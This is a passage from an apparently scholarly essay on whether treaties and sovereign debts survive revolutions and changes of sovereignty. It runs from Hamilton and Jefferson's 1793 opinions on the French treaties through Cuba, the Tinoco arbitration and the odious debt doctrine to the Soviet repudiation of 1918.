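On 2 May Hamilton and Henry Knox, the secretary of war, gave Washington a further answer, with *One-Third of the Answers to the Questions of April 18th* as its covering letter. Hamilton now argued that France was fighting an offensive war. He relied on the Swiss jurist Burlamaqui, who held that whoever takes up arms first starts an offensive war, even with a just cause. By that definition France was the attacker, because it had declared war on each of its enemies, and an ally who had promised help only in a defensive war would owe it nothing. In April Hamilton had been less comfortable with this excuse, which he expected to annoy France about as much as an open suspension would.

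Hamilton treated debts differently from treaties. The United States still owed France for loans from the war of independence, and it had gone on paying after the monarchy fell. Hamilton had to explain why those payments did not commit it to the king's treaties as well. He answered that a debt must be paid "at all events", whatever government takes power, and that "questions of property are very different from those of political connection." He argued that whoever becomes master of a nation's property must pay its debts and may collect what others owe it.

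The distinction makes sense, because handing over money is much the same act whoever receives it, but fighting beside a government depends heavily on which government it is. Hamilton's reason for making new governments pay is that they now hold the assets. He does not appeal to the identity of the state. The 1983 convention similarly ties a new state's share of old debts to the property it receives.

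### Jefferson's answer

Jefferson gave Washington his opinion on 28 April. He argued that the people are the source of all authority in a nation and may change their agents whenever they like, but that what those agents do with the nation's authority remains the nation's act after they leave office. He therefore concluded in *Opinion on Renouncing Treaties with France, 1793* that the treaties were between the two nations, not with "Louis Capet", as the revolutionaries called the deposed king. Both nations, he wrote, had changed their form of government since 1778 but still existed.

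The reminder that America had also changed its government is a strong point. If such a change released an ally from its obligations, Louis XVI would have been free to end his alliance with the United States when it replaced its first constitution in 1789.

Jefferson did not think that treaties bind in all circumstances. A nation, like a person, is excused when performance is impossible or would destroy it. He set three limits on this excuse:

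- The danger must be great, inevitable and imminent.
- A nation may drop only the clause that creates the danger. The other party may then decide whether to treat the whole agreement as void.
- The nation that withdraws must pay compensation where it can.

Jefferson then considered the dangers Hamilton feared. If France became a military despotism, he argued, the Americans would be no worse off than in 1778, when they allied with "a perfect despotism". If it became a stable republic, most Americans would be delighted. He compared an unknown danger from an unknown government to a bogeyman in the dark, and argued that if mere possibilities could cancel contracts, no contract would be valid.

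Only the guarantee of the islands could plausibly draw the United States into war, and Jefferson doubted that it would. France had not asked for help, the islands might not need it, and the Americans might be unable to give it. The Americans also had a claim to some patience from France. A note in the *Thomas Jefferson Papers* explains that France had guaranteed American territory in return, and that the United States had never asked it to help remove the British from posts they still held on American soil. Classics of Strategy's *American Classics* adds that Jefferson expected France to prefer a neutral America, whose ships could bring it food.

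Jefferson also rejected the claim that keeping the treaties would be a new act of alliance. Hamilton had said only that the United States could void the treaties, not that they were already void. The United States could therefore keep them by doing nothing, and Jefferson could not see how doing nothing would breach neutrality. But renouncing them without good cause, he argued, would give France a just reason for war.

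Jefferson had the better argument about whether a nation's treaties survive a revolution. Hamilton's principle would let a country leave a treaty whenever a change in its partner's politics made the treaty inconvenient, even if that change came from an ordinary election. In November 1792, France cited natural right to justify opening the river Scheldt to shipping, despite treaties that reserved it to the Dutch. Hamilton was quick to condemn this plea as destructive of all treaty rights, although his own case for suspension relied on a similar appeal to what he called a plain dictate of reason.

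Hamilton's worry about who spoke for France was more serious. The continuity of the French nation did not settle which of two rival claimants could call on its allies. Jefferson's principles resolve the puzzle about the captured island, because the island belonged to France and the dead king's heir did not represent France. But this holds only if the French people had accepted the Republic, and in the spring of 1793 a foreign government could reasonably wonder whether they had. Hamilton weakened this argument when he reluctantly agreed to receive Genet.

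### Real treaties in Grotius, Pufendorf, Wolff and Vattel

No court could decide the matter, so the two sides appealed to the standard writers on the law of nations. Jefferson copied passages from four of them: the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, the Germans Samuel Pufendorf and Christian Wolff, and the Swiss Emmerich de Vattel. He set the passages side by side on one sheet, in the languages of the editions he owned, and translated them for Washington.

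| Writer | Why a treaty survives a change of government | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Grotius | The same body remains, though its head has changed | The treaty's object is peculiar to one form of government, as when free cities ally to defend their freedom |
| Pufendorf | The people stay the same, and a new king accepts the crown with its engagements | Two republics ally to protect their liberty, and one of them later freely gives up its republican government |
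| Wolff | Association makes a people, and the manner of governing does not | The reason for the alliance was particular to popular government |
| Vattel | An ally is the ally of the state, and has no right to judge its domestic changes | The change makes the alliance useless, dangerous or disagreeable to the other party |

Wolff's reason is nearly the opposite of Aristotle's suggestion that a city's identity lies chiefly in its constitution. But Wolff, Grotius and Pufendorf all made an exception for treaties whose purpose was to protect a form of government. Such a treaty ends automatically when that government falls, whatever either party wants, because there is nothing left to protect. The exception did not apply to the alliance of 1778, in which each side guaranteed the other's territory.

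Hamilton needed Vattel's exception because it gives the other party a choice. The passage was his side's main authority, and Jefferson attacked it in three ways.

Jefferson first quoted Grotius, Pufendorf and Wolff against the passage from Vattel that Hamilton relied on. They supported him less directly than he implied, because the passages he quoted mostly concern treaties made with republics, and France had been a monarchy in 1778. Only Grotius helped him on this point, by remarking that a government exercised by a king is still the government of the people. Jefferson didn't have to press the point, since Hamilton had already conceded that the treaties were "real", meaning that they bound the nation and not just the king.

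Jefferson then quoted Vattel's own statements, elsewhere in the same book, that a disadvantageous treaty is still valid and that only the threat of ruin frees a nation from it. If nations could escape every bargain that hurt them, "there would be nothing firm in the contracts of nations". Jefferson concluded that Vattel's sentence about useless or disagreeable alliances was a slip. That seems too quick, because Vattel could consistently hold a nation to a bad bargain but release it from one with an ally that has since changed.

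Jefferson's last reply accepted Vattel's rule but denied that it applied. Vattel allowed the exception because a nation could truthfully say that it would never have allied itself with its partner under its new government. The Americans had allied themselves with an absolute monarch, and their ally was now a republic like their own. "Who is the American," Jefferson asked, who could say that he would have refused a republic? This argument was enough to defeat the case for renouncing the treaties in April 1793, but it would have failed if France had already become a military despotism, which Hamilton had named as one possible outcome and which Napoleon Bonaparte established at the end of the decade. In that case Jefferson had only his general rule of waiting until the danger was real.

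### How the treaties ended

Washington issued his proclamation on 22 April, before Jefferson had finished his opinion. It left out the word "neutrality" at Jefferson's request. Washington received Genet and neither suspended nor renounced the treaties, so Jefferson's view prevailed in practice. The United States also stayed out of the war, as Hamilton had wished.

Relations with France later collapsed as French ships seized American ones. On 7 July 1798, according to an official text of the time reproduced by HistoryCentral, Congress declared the United States "of right freed and exonerated" from the treaties. In the preamble to *An Act to Declare the Treaties Heretofore Concluded with France*, Congress gave as its reasons that France had repeatedly violated the treaties, refused reparation and rebuffed American attempts to negotiate, and was still carrying on "a system of predatory violence".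 The preamble does not mention the revolution or the death of the king.

Congress's ground therefore depended on continuity, because the Republic could violate the king's treaties only if they bound it. American officials went on to apply the same principle more widely. *Traditions of Early American Treaty Inheritance*, a law journal article, traces how they came to favour universal succession and reports that, from the Louisiana Purchase onwards, they also asserted it towards other countries that had changed their constitutions.

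### Whether Jefferson contradicted himself

In 1789 Jefferson wrote that one generation has no power to bind the next, and in 1793 that a nation's treaties survive a revolution. These claims are compatible because a revolution can replace a government while nearly all of the nation's adults stay the same. The 1778 treaties with France were 15 years old in 1793, within his limit of 19, so most of the adults of 1778 should still have been alive. By his rule the treaties would have become void in 1797, about a year before Congress ended them.

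Jefferson still held his earlier doctrine in 1813, when he wrote to his son-in-law that "the earth belongs to the living" (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to John Wayles Eppes*).

Jefferson's reasons in 1789 and 1793 are harder to reconcile than his conclusions. The guarantee in the alliance had no end date, and by his 1789 argument nobody could make such a promise for more than 19 years. In 1793 he mentioned no such limit. He argued that the treaties held because the nations still existed, and he quoted Grotius, who said that a treaty with a free people lasts because "the subject is a permanent thing". If a nation is permanent in that sense, the death of a majority of its adults is no reason for its debts to lapse.

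Jefferson also treated a nation's rights in the first text, and its duties in the second, as the sum of its members' own. This leaves unclear how a nation's duty could outlive the people whose duties make it up. He could consistently have said that the nation survives every change of government but that no majority can bind it beyond its own generation's lifetime. He would then have had to give up Grotius's reason for holding that the nation survives.

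Jefferson held that a nation's agents bind it when they act with its authority, but he also called the French monarchy of 1778 a perfect despotism. He did not explain in his opinion how a despot came to have the nation's authority. The democrats in Aristotle's *Politics* who refused to honour a tyrant's contracts would have asked him to. Madison's idea of tacit assent would provide an answer, since the French had long put up with their king. But if silence under a despot can commit a nation to an alliance, it can also commit the nation to his debts, and Jefferson would then need another reason to cancel them after 19 years.

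## Cuba, Costa Rica and the doctrine of odious debt

Two later disputes concerned how far a colonial power or a usurper can bind the people it rules to repay its debts. In 1898 the United States, after defeating Spain in war, refused to let Cuba inherit debts that Spain had run up while fighting Cuban rebels. In 1923 an arbitrator ruled that a usurper's government had bound Costa Rica, but that a bank could not make the country repay money meant for the usurper's own use. Alexander Sack, a Russian émigré lawyer, set out the doctrine of odious debt in a French treatise in 1927. Lawyers and campaigners cite both disputes as precedents for the doctrine, though neither fits it closely.

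### What Spain charged to Cuba

The peace talks opened in Paris on 1 October 1898. Spain had already agreed to "relinquish" Cuba and to cede Puerto Rico. Its commissioners proposed that the United States accept Cuba together with the debts that Spain had lawfully contracted for the island's service or charged to the Cuban treasury. The American commissioners replied on 14 October with a history of those debts, which appears in the New York Journal's *Secret Proceedings of the Peace Commission*.

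| Date | Debt charged to Cuba | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1861 | None | Cuba ran surpluses, and over $20 million went to Madrid from 1856 to 1861 |
| 1864 to 1868 | $3 million, rising to $18 million | Expeditions to Santo Domingo and Mexico, then further loans |
| 1880 | Over $170 million | The war of 1868 to 1878 against Cuban independence |
| 1898 | About $172 million in newer bonds, plus a war loan of $160 million | Refinancing, and fighting the rising that began in 1895 |

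Large bills from the last war also remained unpaid. Estimates of the total when the fighting ended ranged from $406 million to $520 million, according to Ludington, Gulati and Brophy (2010), in *Applied Legal History*. Spain had promised to pay the bondholders out of Cuban revenue. A Spanish bank collected $7.8 million a year through the Havana custom house for interest and repayments on one 1886 bond issue alone.

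### Why the Americans refused

The commissioners argued mainly about who had borrowed the money. Officials appointed by the Spanish crown ran the Cuban treasury, and the parliament in Madrid voted its budget. Spain added any shortfall in the island's revenue to the Cuban debt. Cuba had no power to borrow for itself, and "the Spanish nation" guaranteed the bonds. The commissioners concluded that these were Spain's debts, "in whose creation Cuba had no voice."

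Ludington and colleagues compare this to a company-law case in which a parent firm has shifted its own costs onto a subsidiary and a court ignores the legal separation between them. In Fleming's terms, it is an argument about attribution.

The Americans also made a moral argument. If only a minority of Cubans had wanted independence, it would be wrong to charge the whole island for suppressing them. If most Cubans had wanted it, they would be paying for their own defeat, which would be worse. The first point is weak, since taxpayers everywhere pay for putting down revolts that most of them never joined. The second is much stronger. The Athenian democrats had accepted such a burden in 403 BC, but they chose it to make peace with fellow citizens, whereas Spain wanted to impose it on people who were leaving Spanish rule.

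Later in the talks, the commissioners argued that Spain's guarantee proved the debt was national and also made plain the "noxious risk" the lenders had taken from the start. Investors who ask for a second guarantor usually have some doubt about the first. This is a good reason to leave them to collect from Spain, but it would not by itself justify cancelling the debt.

Spain's best precedents came from its own former colonies. Its commissioners pointed out that Argentina, Uruguay and Bolivia had all taken over debts the crown had contracted for their territories, and that Bolivia's 1847 treaty covered even wartime debts. They argued that the obligations were part of the sovereignty being handed over. The Americans answered that a sovereign's power to borrow passes with the territory but its existing loans do not, because "the power to create is not the thing created."

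Spain then offered to let arbitrators divide the debt, so that Cuba would bear only the part that had paid for improvements on the island. The Cubans had not been invited to Paris to give their views. The American commissioners were tempted by the offer and cabled President McKinley to ask whether they could at least encourage the Cubans to accept debts for peaceful public works. He refused. A few days later his secretary of state, Hay, in *Mr. Hay to Mr. Day*, approved taking over Spanish debts for public works "of a pacific character" in the Philippines. Washington thus accepted the principle for the Philippines, which it meant to keep, but not for Cuba, which it had promised to set free.

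In *Mr. Day to Mr. Adee*, the chief American commissioner, Day, told the president that the Spanish delegation was prepared to break off the talks over the debt unless it could win some concession elsewhere. The United States eventually paid Spain $20 million for the Philippines. Mauro Megliani, an Italian lawyer, regards this as disguised compensation for the Cuban debt in *The Odious Debt Doctrine* (2024). Day's telegram gives that reading some support, but the sum was only 4 or 5 per cent of what Spain had charged to Cuba.

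The U.S. government's *Treaty of Peace*, signed on 10 December 1898, has no clause that transfers the Cuban debt or declares it unlawful. Spain gave up its claim to the island and remained liable to the bondholders, most of whom were French or British. Spain never accepted the American reasoning. In 1909 it asked independent Cuba to pay a share, but Cuba declined on the ground that the treaty had ended any obligation.

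Cuba passed from one state to another, which limits the case's use as a precedent for rebels who take over an existing state. Spain survived the loss of Cuba, so the creditors still had a debtor, whereas a bank that lent to a fallen dictator has no second state to turn to. Also, under the 1983 Vienna Convention's rules for former colonies, Cuba would have owed nothing unless it agreed to, even if Spain had spent all the money on Cuban schools.

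### The Tinoco arbitration

Costa Rica's dispute followed a change of government. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, used the army to overthrow President Alfredo González. He then held an election, won it by about 61,000 votes to 259, and brought in a new constitution. Twenty governments, including the Vatican's, recognised his. The United States refused to, and warned its citizens not to expect diplomatic help with claims arising from business with him. Britain, France and Italy also withheld recognition. Tinoco governed peacefully for two years, then lost popularity. He left for Europe in August 1919, and his government collapsed a few weeks later.

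In August 1920 the restored Congress passed a law, over the president's veto, that annulled every contract the executive had made with private parties under Tinoco and cancelled an issue of 15 million colones in banknotes. Britain took up the cases of two companies harmed by the law. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones of the cancelled notes, and an oil company had a concession to explore half the country. Britain and Costa Rica asked William Howard Taft, the American chief justice and a former president, to decide. The United Nations has published his award as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

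Costa Rica argued that Tinoco could not have bound it, because he had seized power in breach of the constitution of 1871. Taft replied that a revolution always breaks the old constitution, so on this argument no revolution could create a government. He held that the test was whether Tinoco had been in control, with the people's acquiescence and no rival government in the country, and found that Tinoco had been.

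Costa Rica also argued that Britain and the United States had refused to recognise Tinoco. Taft agreed that non-recognition can be evidence that a government lacks control. But it carries much less weight when states withhold recognition because they object to how a ruler came to power, as the United States did. Non-recognition also did not prevent Britain from bringing the claims, because Costa Rica had not relied on Britain's position to its detriment.

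Taft quoted the lawyer John Bassett Moore for the general rule that a state must answer for a usurper's acts. Moore had been secretary to the American commissioners in Paris in 1898, and evidently saw no conflict between that rule and their refusal to accept the Cuban debt.

The bank lost on narrower grounds. On 16 July 1919, when its agent knew that the Tinocos were about to leave, it accepted a government deposit of 1 million colones in makeshift notes. The next day it credited the government with $200,000. On 2 August it paid out half of that for Federico Tinoco's expenses as head of state on his coming trip abroad, and half to his brother José Joaquín, as four years' salary and costs for a new post as minister to Italy. Taft thought it absurd to pay an envoy four years in advance for a government that was about to fall. The bank had to prove that it had supplied money to the government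 "for its legitimate use", and he held that it had not.

The bank still got something back. José Joaquín had died in the street disturbances of August 1919, and Costa Rica had sued his estate for the $100,000 he had received and obtained a mortgage from his widow. Taft reasoned that Costa Rica could not deny owing the bank this money and also keep the mortgage. He ruled that Costa Rica must hand the mortgage over to the bank, and that the bank must then return the notes.

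Taft also rejected the oil concession, but under Tinoco's own constitution. The concession included tax exemptions that only the full Congress could grant, and only one chamber had approved it. Taft therefore held foreign companies to Tinoco's law, which makes sense only if Tinoco's government was a real one.

The award concerns theft more than oppression. Taft asked whether the bank's money had reached the government, not whether the government had spent money well or had a right to rule. A loan to buy rifles for Tinoco's army would probably have passed his test, because armies are an ordinary public expense. The bank that financed an old army's helicopters could cite his award in its favour.

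### Sack's conditions

Sack had no quarrel with the general rule. He held that a political transformation leaves a state's debts as they were, while a change of territory may allow lawyers to divide them or even cancel some. Odious debts were his exception. Ludington and Gulati, in *A Convenient Untruth*, summarise his conditions as follows:

1. A despotic regime contracted the debt, without the people's consent.
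2. The people received no benefit from it.
3. The creditors knew both of these things.

The state that refuses to pay has to prove all three. Sack reasoned that a lender who knowingly makes a loan against the people's interests commits a hostile act against the nation, and so cannot expect the nation to repay it. He also allowed that a debt might be only partly odious, in which case the state must repay the part that had benefited the population.

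Megliani, who quotes the French, words the second condition differently: the regime must have borrowed for purposes contrary to the people's interests. The two versions give different results when a project fails. If a dictator borrows to build a dam and it collapses, the people have gained nothing, but the purpose was good and the lender had no reason to suspect otherwise. Under Megliani's wording, the country would still owe the money, which seems right because a lender can find out what a loan is for but cannot know in advance how well the project will turn out.

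Lawyers have since sorted odious debts into classes. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur for the work that led to the 1983 convention, distinguished war debts from subjugation debts, which are incurred to hold down or colonise a people. Spain's Cuban loans are the usual example of subjugation debt. Another is the debt Prussia took on to settle Germans on Polish land, which Poland did not inherit under the Treaty of Versailles. The convention does not cover regime debts, which one political regime leaves to the next in the same state, although most people now mean these by "odious debt".

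### War debts

Victors have often refused to pay debts that their enemies took on to fight them. Britain promised to pay the Transvaal's debts when it annexed the country in 1877, but when it annexed the Boer republics after the war of 1899 to 1902, it refused to take over the loans that had financed their armies. The peace treaty did allow people who had accepted the republics' war notes in exchange for something of value to submit them as evidence of their losses. They received at most two shillings in the pound, or 10 per cent.

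The victors of the American Civil War wrote the same rule into the Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment cancelled all debts "incurred in aid of insurrection or rebellion against the United States", and the Southern states had to ratify it to regain their seats in Congress. The Supreme Court then judged each debt by its purpose, voiding those that had supported the rebellion and upholding those that had maintained ordinary civil administration. This case is a closer parallel to a modern civil war than Cuba is, because the Southern states continued to exist and only their governments changed.

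Other new governments have paid. For political reasons, Czechoslovakia took on a third of Austria's debt from the First World War. In 1949 Indonesia first rejected the debts the Dutch had contracted to fight its independence movement, but accepted part of them later in the negotiations.

The rule against war debts depends on who won, not on whether the government was despotic or which side had the better cause. If rebels overthrew an elected government, the rule would cancel the loans that government had used to defend itself. The rule is appealing in cases like Cuba because the people asked to pay were the people the money had been used against.

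The same reasoning can apply to debts incurred by rebels. In 1849 an American called Jarvis supplied José Antonio Páez with a ship and weapons for a failed uprising in Venezuela. Páez came to power by other means in 1861. Two years later, as his government was collapsing, he paid Jarvis in state bonds. An arbitration commissioner later held that Venezuela did not owe the money. In his Tinoco award, Taft thought this decision plainly right, since the debt was "a personal obligation of Paez, if it was an obligation at all."

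### Whether the borrower must be a despot

Sack wrote so loosely that lawyers still disagree about what he required. On the traditional reading, only an irregular regime such as a dictatorship or a colonial empire can contract an odious debt. In *Rethinking Odious Debt*, Pénet (2018) prefers a second reading, on which misuse of the money and the lender's complicity are enough, so an elected government can contract one too.

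Jeff King, a legal scholar who has written a restatement of the doctrine, keeps the absence of consent as a condition. So do the UN Human Rights Council's guiding principles on foreign debt, which list the same conditions as the usual summary of Sack, except that they refer to consent instead of despotism. The difference matters in cases like Tinoco's. He was a usurper with overwhelming popular support early in his rule, so his loans from that time might count as a despot's and yet have the people's consent. In democracies, ministers sometimes borrow secretly without the required parliamentary approval, and some lawyers now treat that as a lack of consent.

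Ludington and colleagues argue that the precedents do not support either kind of condition. The American commissioners in Paris never disputed that an autocratic Spain could borrow, and they insisted that Spain still owed the money. Taft held that Tinoco's right to rule was irrelevant. American states had also repudiated debts that no despot had incurred. After the financial panic of 1837, Mississippi refused to pay $7 million, and Florida, Michigan and Arkansas refused to pay smaller sums, each owed largely to foreign investors.

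They are right about Taft. The Cuban record is less clear than they suggest, because the commissioners did complain that Cuba had had no voice in the borrowing, but they used this to argue that the debt was Spain's, not that a people must consent to a debt before it can bind them. The state repudiations are even weaker evidence. Some courts upheld them because officials had exceeded their authority, and others because nobody could sue a state in a federal court, which does not show that the debts were invalid.

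Ludington and colleagues also think that both disputes support Sack's other two conditions, which concern lack of benefit to the population and the lender's knowledge. This is fair for Cuba. The Costa Rican dispute supports them less well, because Taft objected to private use of the money, and most loans that fail to benefit a population are very different from a payment to a fleeing president.

Pénet drops the condition of despotism for a practical reason. Most states with crushing debts are now democracies, and he thinks lenders often push them into borrowing. His main example is Greece, which agreed in 2000 to pay €5 billion for German submarines. A former defence minister later went to prison for taking bribes. In 2001 the bank Goldman Sachs arranged a €2.8 billion currency deal that disguised part of Greece's debt, and Greece ended up owing over €5 billion on the deal. Pénet calls both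 this deal and the IMF's rescue loan odious because, he argues, the lenders knew their loans would harm the population.

The bribes fit the doctrine fairly well, since a lender who helps to corrupt a minister is in much the same position as the Royal Bank. The rescue loan is a harder case. An elected government accepted it openly, in an emergency, and people still dispute whether the alternative would have been worse. If such a loan counts as odious, an incoming party could make the same argument against any debt its defeated opponents had handled badly. Limiting the doctrine to debts the people did not consent to prevents this. Voters who chose the government, and could have removed it, have a weaker complaint than the subjects of a dictator.

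Megliani would have the state repay only what helped the population. Spending on hospitals, schools and roads would count as beneficial, but money that a ruler stole or spent on political prisons would not. Under a dictatorship, neutral items such as government offices would count only at their current value. If a dictator spent $10 million of borrowed money on an office block that is now worth $4 million, the country would owe $4 million.

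This resembles Madison's test for inherited debts. The main difficulty with Megliani's version is that money is interchangeable. A government that borrows for hospitals can move its own tax revenue from hospitals to the secret police. The loan then looks beneficial, although its effect was to pay for more secret police.

Megliani supports his proposal by pointing out that past creditors usually got something, including half the money in the Tinoco case and a tenth in the Boer case. But neither sum measured a benefit to the population. The Royal Bank got half because Costa Rica happened to have obtained a mortgage for that amount.

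### Who would decide, and when

Any exception for odious debts needs an impartial judge, because the parties to a dispute are poorly placed to decide it. In 1898 the United States refused arbitration. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, it would not take over loans that the League of Nations had arranged to rescue the Austrian economy. The loan terms required Austria to remain independent, which the German government declared was against the interests of the Austrian people. This argument has the same form as Sack's doctrine, and the case shows how easily a government can use the doctrine in bad faith. European lenders had to negotiate separate settlements, and Germany accepted liability only after the Second World War.

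Debtor states are biased too. In Costa Rica, the Congress that annulled Tinoco's contracts had also elected the judges who would have heard the bank's case. Taft was acceptable because both states had agreed to him. Judges in New York or London would now often decide, because New York or English law governs most contracts for loans to states.

The timing of the court's judgment matters as much. A court that examines a loan after the regime has fallen can see where the money went, as Taft could from the government's account books. But this leaves lenders to guess, perhaps twenty years ahead, how a court will judge a borrower's spending. Ludington and colleagues suggest that many would stop lending if a new government could call any failed project odious. A banker who knowingly lends to a thief faces a simpler risk that he can price, because he is betting that the thief will stay in power long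 enough to repay him.

In *Odious Debts* (2006), the economists Michael Kremer and Seema Jayachandran proposed that an independent body declare a regime odious in advance. Loans made to the regime after the declaration would not bind its successors, while earlier loans would remain valid. Lenders would know which loans successors had to repay, and few would lend to a regime whose successor could lawfully refuse to pay. A successor that did refuse would not deter new lenders, since they would not have expected it to repay those loans. Would-be dictators would have less to gain from seizing power, because they would find it harder to borrow in the country's name.

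The proposal is attractive because it punishes nobody for a past mistake, but it depends heavily on the body that issues the declarations. Ludington and colleagues use Tinoco to show how hard that body's work would be. Washington had in effect issued such a declaration against his regime two weeks after the coup, and twenty other governments disagreed. His replacement, Julio Acosta, won an almost uncontested election, and the United States at first refused to recognise him too. The body would have had to choose between two weak claims to legitimacy, under pressure from the powers that wanted oil concessions. Taft could have held the American warning against the bank but chose not to.

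Such declarations face further objections. States with powerful allies might never receive one, and lenders could take its absence as approval. The rule would not cover an elected president who steals a loan, or a ruler who borrows heavily while governing decently and later turns brutal. A declaration would also stop loans for clinics as well as prisons unless the body made exceptions, which would require it to inspect individual loans after all. It would not affect existing debts, which are what most campaigners care about.

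Megliani describes a 2015 treaty proposal that deals with some of this by combining the two methods. Contracts with states classed as prone to odious debt would be void unless lender and borrower followed rules of responsible lending, so a careful lender could still finance a clinic. Megliani doubts that the UN General Assembly would adopt such a treaty or that many states would join it.

Lenders would also adapt to whatever rule was in force. They might ask for proof of how a government spent the money, charge more, or demand collateral they could seize abroad. Some of this would be welcome, but honest governments would also bear part of the cost, particularly new ones in countries with a bad history. During the Civil War, investors in London still remembered that Mississippi had repudiated its debts more than twenty years earlier, and an American agent used this to discourage them from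 buying Confederate bonds.

### The doctrine's legal standing

No treaty in force contains the doctrine. Bedjaoui wanted it in the 1983 convention, but the states at the conference left it out. The convention defines a state debt as an obligation arising "in conformity with international law", which might let a future tribunal exclude some odious debts, depending on what international law came to forbid.

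The doctrine of odious debt has not become customary law either, which would require a general practice that states follow because they believe it binding. Megliani reports that most scholars think the doctrine does not meet this requirement. He adds that nobody invoked it in settling debts after decolonisation, although Pénet gives Algeria in 1962 as a counterexample. The Soviet repudiation of 1918 offers little support for the doctrine, since the Bolsheviks rejected a whole class's debts without asking who had benefited from each loan.

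Sack's authority has also shrunk. The writings of the most highly qualified scholars count as a secondary source of international law, so campaigners had a reason to make him sound important, and they described him as a former tsarist minister and a leading Paris professor. Ludington and Gulati found that he was neither, and that his other writing consistently favoured creditors. He did not cite the Tinoco award as a case of odious debt, though he discussed it elsewhere in the treatise. These findings do not weaken his argument, but they mean it has to be judged on its merits rather than on his standing.

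Domestic courts have no binding rule on odious debt to apply, and Megliani thinks the United States and Britain are unlikely to adopt one that leaves lenders with nothing. Britain does have a milder law. After a London court ordered Zambia to pay an investor $15.4 million, Parliament passed the Debt Relief Act 2010, which limits what creditors can recover in British courts on certain old debts of very poor countries. The limit depends on what a country can afford, so judges don't have to decide whether its former rulers were odious.

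A state that wants to challenge a loan today does better with ordinary law on fraud, corruption and the limits of officials' authority. In 2019 and 2020, Mozambique's Constitutional Council declared invalid the government's guarantees of loans to three state-owned companies, because ministers had acted without the parliamentary approval that the constitution required. The decisions did not depend on a change of regime or a finding that any government was despotic.

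The phrase "odious debt" can still have influence outside the courts. Pénet thinks it helped win debt relief for Iraq after 2003, even though no court ever ruled that the debts were odious.

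## Russia and China: revolutionary governments that refused to pay

Soviet Russia and the People's Republic of China repudiated nearly all the foreign debts of earlier regimes, including loans for railways that their people went on using. This went further than the doctrine of odious debt, which would let a state refuse particular loans for particular reasons. Decades later, each country paid some foreign creditors a small part of their claims.

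### Warnings to the tsar's lenders

In December 1905, during a revolution that nearly brought down Tsar Nicholas II, the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' delegates in the Russian capital, published a financial manifesto. The delegates urged people to withdraw their savings in gold and announced that Russia would not repay loans the government had taken out while at war with its own people. They argued that the autocracy had never "received any authority from the people" and was ruling Russia like conquered territory. The government arrested them a day later, according to a recollection by Leon Trotsky, one of their leaders, that appears in International Viewpoint's *Russia*.

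Lenders could easily have known about this, since a cable of 18 December, reproduced in Papers Past's *Revolt in Russia*, carried the news as far as New Zealand. French investors still bought most of a very large loan in 1906, which International Viewpoint's *Russian loans never die* puts at 2.25 billion francs. The loan helped the tsar to keep up payments on earlier debts. The French government had been promoting Russian bonds since the 1890s to strengthen its ties with Russia. In *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*, the economic historian Oosterlinck (2004) suggests that savers may have expected the French government to rescue them. It had already reimbursed French investors for about half of what they had lent to Maximilian, the emperor France installed in Mexico, after the Mexican government refused to recognise those loans.

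A more moderate group gave a second warning in July 1906, after the tsar dissolved the Duma, Russia's first elected parliament. In Alpha History's *The Vyborg Manifesto (1906)*, 180 liberal and socialist members declared that the people would never repay loans made without their representatives' consent. This came too late for buyers of the big loan. It also applied only until a parliament met again, which happened in 1907 with a new Duma.

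The opposition's warnings that it would not repay the government's loans make it hard for anyone who bought the 1906 bonds to plead ignorance, which matters under Sack's doctrine of odious debt. But the opposition did not govern Russia when it gave those warnings. If they were enough to make the loans unenforceable, any party could make a government's loans unenforceable by announcing that it would not pay.

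### The decree of 1918

Nicholas abdicated in March 1917. The Provisional Government that replaced him promised to repay his debts and took new loans to stay in the war against Germany, according to the socialist magazine Against the Current (2018). The Bolsheviks overthrew it in November. Their cabinet adopted a decree on the debts in January 1918, and the soviets' Central Executive Committee approved it on 3 February.

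The Central Executive Committee's *Decree on Annulment of State Loans* (1918) cancelled all loans made by "the governments of the Russian landowners and bourgeoisie", and all foreign loans "without exception". Russian citizens of small means could still exchange up to 10,000 roubles of old bonds for a new Soviet loan, but foreigners with equally small holdings could not. The decree also protected savings deposits and allowed co-operatives and town councils to apply for compensation.

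The cancelled debts came to about 60 billion roubles, including 16 billion owed abroad, according to the Presidential Library's *The decree on abolition of the state loans*. An article in *Pravda* that February put Britain's claims at 7.5 billion, France's at 5.5 billion, Germany's at 1.25 billion and the Netherlands' at 750 million. The United States, Japan, Switzerland and Italy together held the remaining 1 billion. Leo Pasvolsky and Harold Moulton, who studied the debts in 1924, put the foreign total at 13.8 billion. They estimated that France held 80 per cent of the government's pre-war foreign debt, and Britain 70 per cent of what the government had borrowed during the First World War.

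The decree went much further than the earlier warnings. The delegates of 1905 had objected to loans made during the tsar's war on his people, and the Duma members to loans made without a parliament. Neither objection covered a railway loan from the 1890s or the debts of the Provisional Government, which was not an autocracy, but the decree cancelled both. The Bolsheviks saw the Provisional Government as another government of the propertied classes, so a loan's date and purpose made no difference to them.

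The American ambassador, Francis, cabled that the Bolshevik decree repudiated all foreign obligations "to the extent present government has power" (*The Ambassador in Russia (Francis) to the Secretary of State*). *Russia's Repudiated Loans*, a report in Papers Past, says that nineteen Allied and neutral governments told the Bolsheviks they did not recognise the decree and would later insist on satisfaction for their citizens' losses. Documents listed by the US State Department's Office of the Historian show that Britain took over payments on the Russian debt for a time and then stopped.

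Investors did not believe the decree was final. Oosterlinck tracked the daily Paris price of one 1906 bond through 1918 and 1919. It stood at 55 per cent of face value the day after the repudiation and lost less than 3 per cent in the following week. It never fell below 45 per cent in those two years, and it reached 62.5 per cent in October 1919, when an anti-Bolshevik army was advancing towards Moscow. Trading was thin for months at a time, so the prices are a rough guide, but they suggest that buyers thought someone other than the Bolsheviks might pay, perhaps a new Russian government, the countries breaking away from the old empire, or France.

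### Genoa and the later settlements

After winning the civil war, the Bolsheviks met their creditors at a conference in Genoa in the spring of 1922. Experts from Britain, France, Italy, Belgium and Japan demanded that Russia pay all its debts and either return nationalised foreign property or pay compensation for it. The Soviet delegation rejected these demands on 20 April, according to a note on the Marxists Internet Archive (1922), and claimed compensation for the damage foreign troops had done in the civil war.

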